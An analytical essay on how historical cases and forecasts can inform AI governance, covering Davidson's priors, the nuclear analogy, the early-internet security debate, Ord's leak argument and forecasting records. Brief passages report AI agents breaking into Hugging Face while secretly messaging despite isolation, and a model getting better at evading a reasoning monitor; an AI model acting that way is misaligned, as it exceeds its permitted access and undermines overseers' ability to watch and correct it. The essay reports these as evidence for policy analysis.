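Past technologies can help people plan for advanced AI in two ways. Planners can use old cases as data to estimate how likely a danger is or how soon a technology will arrive. They can also use old cases to suggest what might go wrong, and then check each suggestion against evidence about AI. The second use requires much less historical evidence, because a single case can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, even though it can't show how common the danger is.

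### Why past cases give poor odds

History offers very few cases comparable to AI, so even a record without catastrophes can't rule out a very high risk. Suppose a historian finds five comparable technologies, none of which caused a catastrophe. If each had a 45% chance of causing one, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that none did.

Historians also write mostly about cases that mattered. Suppose 200 technologies alarmed experts and ten of them proved disastrous, a rate of 5%. If historians wrote about nine of the disasters and ten of the harmless technologies, 47% of the cases in their accounts would have ended badly.

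The causes are often disputed too, even for the atomic bomb. It is unclear whether Einstein's letter sped up the American programme, so we can't infer from it what a similar letter about AI would achieve. Ord compares his history of the bomb to another traveller's account of a nearby land, rather than a map. In 2022 he hoped there would be no AI arms race, because the world was not on the brink of total war and companies might develop AI instead of governments. That hope looks weaker now that American defence officials talk openly about winning by speed.

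Someone also has to choose the reference class, and this choice can largely determine the answer.

### One estimate, several answers

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to estimate the chance of AGI from historical comparisons alone. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation when AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learned how much effort had gone into the field and that it had not yet produced AGI.

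The simplest method is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has not happened in n years of trying, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next year at 1/(n + 2). By the end of 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. But the same rule would have given AI's founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious goal.

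Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance, 1/X, based on comparable cases. With his preferred settings, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is 16/(X + 79). That is about 9% if X is 100, 4% if X is 300 and 1.5% if X is 1,000.

The value of X depends on what AGI resembles. Davidson used four reference classes, which he summarised in a shorter article for Open Philanthropy.

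| Reference class | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Weight he gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | at least 1% | Most |
| Technology that transforms work and society | at most 9% | Some |
| Other exciting technologies that researchers are working towards | at most 9% | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 6% | Least |

Forecasters also have to use judgement within each class. For technologies that transform society, Davidson counted only two good examples in 10,000 years: the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. That rate alone would make AGI very unlikely in any given decade. He reached a limit as high as 9% only by assuming that such changes are more likely when technology is advancing quickly.

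The estimate also depends on how attempts are counted. The central estimate is 4% if each calendar year counts as one attempt, 8% if attempts depend on how much work researchers have done, and 15% if they depend on computing power. Counting from 2000 and choosing a high initial chance raises the computing-power estimate to 28%. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and he stressed that others would have made different judgements.

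The arrival of AGI is not the same as a danger, but an estimate that can be anywhere from 1% to 28% would be little help in the earlier decision model, because it could justify waiting, a conditional plan or full preparation. Davidson also deliberately ignored how capable AI already was. That was a reasonable way to find a starting point in 2021, but by 2026 most of the useful evidence is about what AI can already do.

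### The nuclear analogy

Writers on AI policy use the atomic bomb more often than any other historical case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then checked the reference lists of the works she had chosen. She left out works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only argued that existing treaties should cover military AI.

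The 43 works cover four problem areas. Some examine early atomic research and attempts to control it. Others apply ideas about deterrence and arms races to the rivalry between countries developing AI. Many discuss international institutions, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A newer group discusses the regulation of nuclear power and, for example, whether AI developers should have to show that certain risks are below a set level.

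Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the technologies are not very similar. It can provide concepts, as when Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure deters any country from trying to dominate the others. It can also show what to avoid. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead is unlikely to attract its rivals. Old proposals for international control of atomic energy also make it easier to discuss equally radical proposals for AI.

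The review is good evidence of how researchers use the nuclear analogy, but it doesn't show that the analogy improves their advice. It includes only works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so it is bound to include few by researchers who thought doing so was pointless.

One small workshop suggests that the benefit of using history is hard to measure. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 people from business, politics and technology imagined a good future with AI in 2045 and worked out how society might have reached it. They received three case studies, on machines that replaced workers, the economic effects of electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The organisers thought history made the discussion more imaginative and more realistic, but they called the workshop a pilot and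 recommended designing future ones to test whether history helps.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think the differences between AI and nuclear technology matter a great deal. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. A nuclear programme needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can restrict. AI has no equivalent, though advanced chips come closest, and smugglers have taken large numbers of them to China. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI depends on how good it is.

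These objections are strong against copying the IAEA, because inspectors need something they can find and count. They are weaker against Hatz's argument, since she counts learning that a nuclear policy won't work for AI as a benefit of the comparison. Horowitz and Kahn also rely on analogies when they recommend learning from the Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, even though airliners are not much like language models either. They acknowledge an exception to their last objection, which is that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage. They consider that idea ambiguous and unproven, but it is what most worries the people who use the nuclear analogy.

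Vermeer compared nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He avoids part of this dispute by distinguishing between kinds of AI. He thinks a system like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor. AI with minimal risks could have light rules like the internet's. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests the approach used for genetic engineering, and he advises caution about copying how governments handled encryption.

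The best historical comparison for an AI model can change over time. While a company is training the model in a huge data centre, it resembles nuclear technology, because officials can see the building and count the chips. If the company then publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and genetic engineering becomes the better comparison. A government that used one analogy for all AI would be wrong about the model either before or after its release.

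### Disputed lessons from the early internet

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses history to argue for acting before harm is visible. It points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. Its three main cases were chosen because regulation might have changed the outcome: tobacco companies drowned out research on smoking, energy companies had internal evidence about climate change, and the internet's builders neglected security.

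The report explicitly does not accuse AI companies of behaving like tobacco companies. In all three cases the danger turned out to be real, so the cases can't show how often early rules would have been a mistake. The report also mentions pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as successes, but much more briefly.

The internet case begins with a 1976 article that recorded 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell student, released a worm meant to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of control and got into 5–10% of those machines within a day. The report calls the failure to build in better security a "missed opportunity" and claims that researchers had identified the weaknesses decades earlier.

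The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, criticised a draft of the report under the heading "Really Bad History". In 1975 the protocol that defines the internet was six years away, personal computers didn't exist and nobody intended the research network to become a public medium. The 1976 article mostly blamed operating systems, not networks. The critics think that early controls would have missed most of the real problems and protected existing telephone companies. They also note that governments backed OSI, an official rival to the internet's protocols, and it failed.

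The critics are right that the article appeared 12 years before the worm, not decades, and that a regulator who read it could not have known what to secure. The final version of the report nevertheless kept the claim. However, the Internet Governance Project goes too far in saying that people can anticipate problems three or four years ahead at most. It offers no evidence for that limit, and Frisch and Peierls described the atomic bomb five years before anyone dropped one. By 1988, seeing the danger didn't take much foresight, because the worm had made it clear before most of the public had used the internet. It is better to ask why so little changed after the worm than why nobody acted in 1975.

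The case works much better as a suggestion of what to check, even though the account of the history was partly wrong. The California writers concluded from it that AI systems that now work in isolation may later interact across networks, so safety rules should allow for this. About a year later, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were exchanging messages even though they were supposed to be isolated.

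### Whether safety research can wait

Ord draws one lesson from the atomic bomb that is specific enough to test in full. Some people had proposed making AI more powerful first and leaving the work on safety and control until just before AGI. Ord argues that this would fail because key ideas would leak within roughly two months to two years, even from a developer as secure as Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time for safety.

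The argument assumes that AI developers are no better than Los Alamos at keeping secrets, that their rivals can quickly turn what they learn into a comparable system, and that the leader has no other way to gain time. It also assumes that the safety research would take longer than the lead would last, but could be started earlier.

The range of two months to two years comes from Soviet spying. Moscow had a summary of the MAUD report about two months after the committee approved it. It learned in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, about two years after American scientists first isolated plutonium. But this is one country spying on one project, and the Germans and Japanese seem to have learned little. Ord thinks the main objection to his argument is that the Soviets had unusual advantages, including an estimated 150 members of communist cells at Cambridge. He replies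 that a belief in open technology might motivate people to leak secrets today.

The weakest step in the historical argument is the inference that a country whose ideas leak will have only a small lead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, even though spying is often thought to have saved it a year or two. Britain took seven years, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries knew a great deal about the design but still had to produce the fissile material.

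AI software is easier to copy than a plutonium plant. Someone who steals a model's weights can use them at once, given enough chips. A developer can also learn from a stronger model without stealing it, for example through distillation, which means training another model on the stronger one's answers. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI saying it had strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation of these two models. This shows that OpenAI takes the problem seriously, but not how much its rivals have learned. A company that sells access to its models probably cannot keep secrets better than Los Alamos did during the war.

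The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough measure of how fast others catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it put the average lag at about three months. There was still a gap in September 2026, when Xiaomi reported that its newest open model scored about 46 on an index where the best closed model scored 58. Both of Epoch's estimates fall within Ord's range, but they don't measure leaks, since open developers also do their own research, read published papers and hire people from competitors. The true lag could be longer if the leading companies have better models that they haven't released.

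Leaks may matter less than Ord thought because several companies already have similarly capable models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index of overall capability and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Epoch estimates that frontier models have recently improved by about 14 points a year, so a two-point lead is worth about seven weeks. The difference could easily be measurement error. Either way, OpenAI would have little lead time even if it never leaked anything.

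A lead over competitors is probably not the only way to gain time. Competitors could slow down together, as some of their executives proposed in September 2026, or governments could make them. OpenAI also paused on its own that month, but only for 11 days, and a neglected field of research might need years.

OpenAI found that, in at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A safeguard that works on one model may therefore work less well on the next. Developers will have to keep repairing their safeguards, which is a good reason to start early. They can't finish early, though, because some problems appear only with the new model.

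Ord's conclusion that safety research can't wait is stronger than his argument for it. The main reasons it can't wait are that competitors are close and each generation of models brings new problems. The history of Soviet spying is a good reason to ask whether the research can wait, but most of the evidence that it can't comes from AI itself.

### How forecasts about AI have done

Forecasters can study AI directly instead of searching for a comparable technology, but few of their important predictions can be checked yet. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) calls the methods immature partly for this reason. Language models drafted most of the study, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

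Some forecasters have expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters said 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that the median expert on its newer panel also seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

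Extending a trend could also give too low a forecast. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which implied a little over three hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, reached about 12 hours.

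Other forecasters have expected change too soon. The Internet Governance Project recalls that the mathematician Norbert Wiener expected automated factories to cause worse unemployment than the Great Depression. More recently, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In early 2026 the project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a development forecast to take two years would take about three.

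In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is larger in real work. He compared *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in either forecast. Naam thinks AI does better on benchmarks than in real work because researchers choose benchmark tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

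METR's measurements may still be right, because they describe a different kind of task. The company data are also limited, because employees decide which tasks to give an AI and four or five months is a short time to judge a trend. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable detail. But his evidence is closer to what a government needs if it is worried about AI doing research without people.

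METR's tests are also reaching the limit of what they can measure. METR said in May 2026 that its tests could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still warned that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Unless the tests improve, nobody will be able to say with much confidence whether a forecast of time horizons in 2027 was right.

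Forecasts of AGI are even harder to judge. In a large survey of AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116. Part of that 69-year gap may be the time businesses take to adopt a technology, but Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of the question alone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

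Groups of forecasters also disagree with one another. In July 2026, the estimate on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute that spring gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, which required the AI to beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

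Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and think this agreement makes those dates more credible. It probably does, but less than it would if the methods were fully independent. The forecasters see the same new AI models and read one another's work, so they could all be overreacting to the same news.

### What a good benchmark forecast leaves out

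Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with specialised software around the model, and 62.7% with the test's standard software, on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. Forecasters who predicted 100% and 60% could both claim to be nearly right. Even a correct forecast of the score might not have shown whether Astra would count as AGI. OpenAI's president suggested that people might later see it as the first AGI, but the organisation behind the test said that even a perfect score would not prove this, because its puzzles are much simpler than the real world.

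An overall score can also hide differences in the ability that matters. Astra leads Epoch's index overall and has a record 170 points in mathematics, but Lee reports that it trails Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A government worried about AI speeding up AI development would probably care more about software than mathematics, so even an accurate forecast of the overall score would have led it to watch the wrong company.

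An AI model's strategic significance also depends on circumstances outside the model. An AI that finds software flaws helps defenders if they can use it first and repair the flaws quickly, but it helps attackers if hospitals and power companies take months to install the repairs. A rival government may respond by negotiating, building its own version or trying to sabotage the leader's data centres, and nobody can tell which from the model's test scores. In 1941 the MAUD Committee estimated the power of an atomic bomb fairly well, but nobody could have used that estimate to predict whether Stalin would later accept international control.

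Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, and to agree on signs that would make them reconsider. One of their examples is an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. This is a sensible sign for a conditional plan, but such projects are far longer than the 16 hours METR could measure reliably in May 2026. Somebody would have to develop a better test before a government could depend on this sign.

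They also recommend making forecasts conditional on policy. An official who learns that a dangerous event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether the government could change that chance. It would be more useful to know how much later the danger would arrive, or how much better prepared the defenders would be, under one policy than under another.
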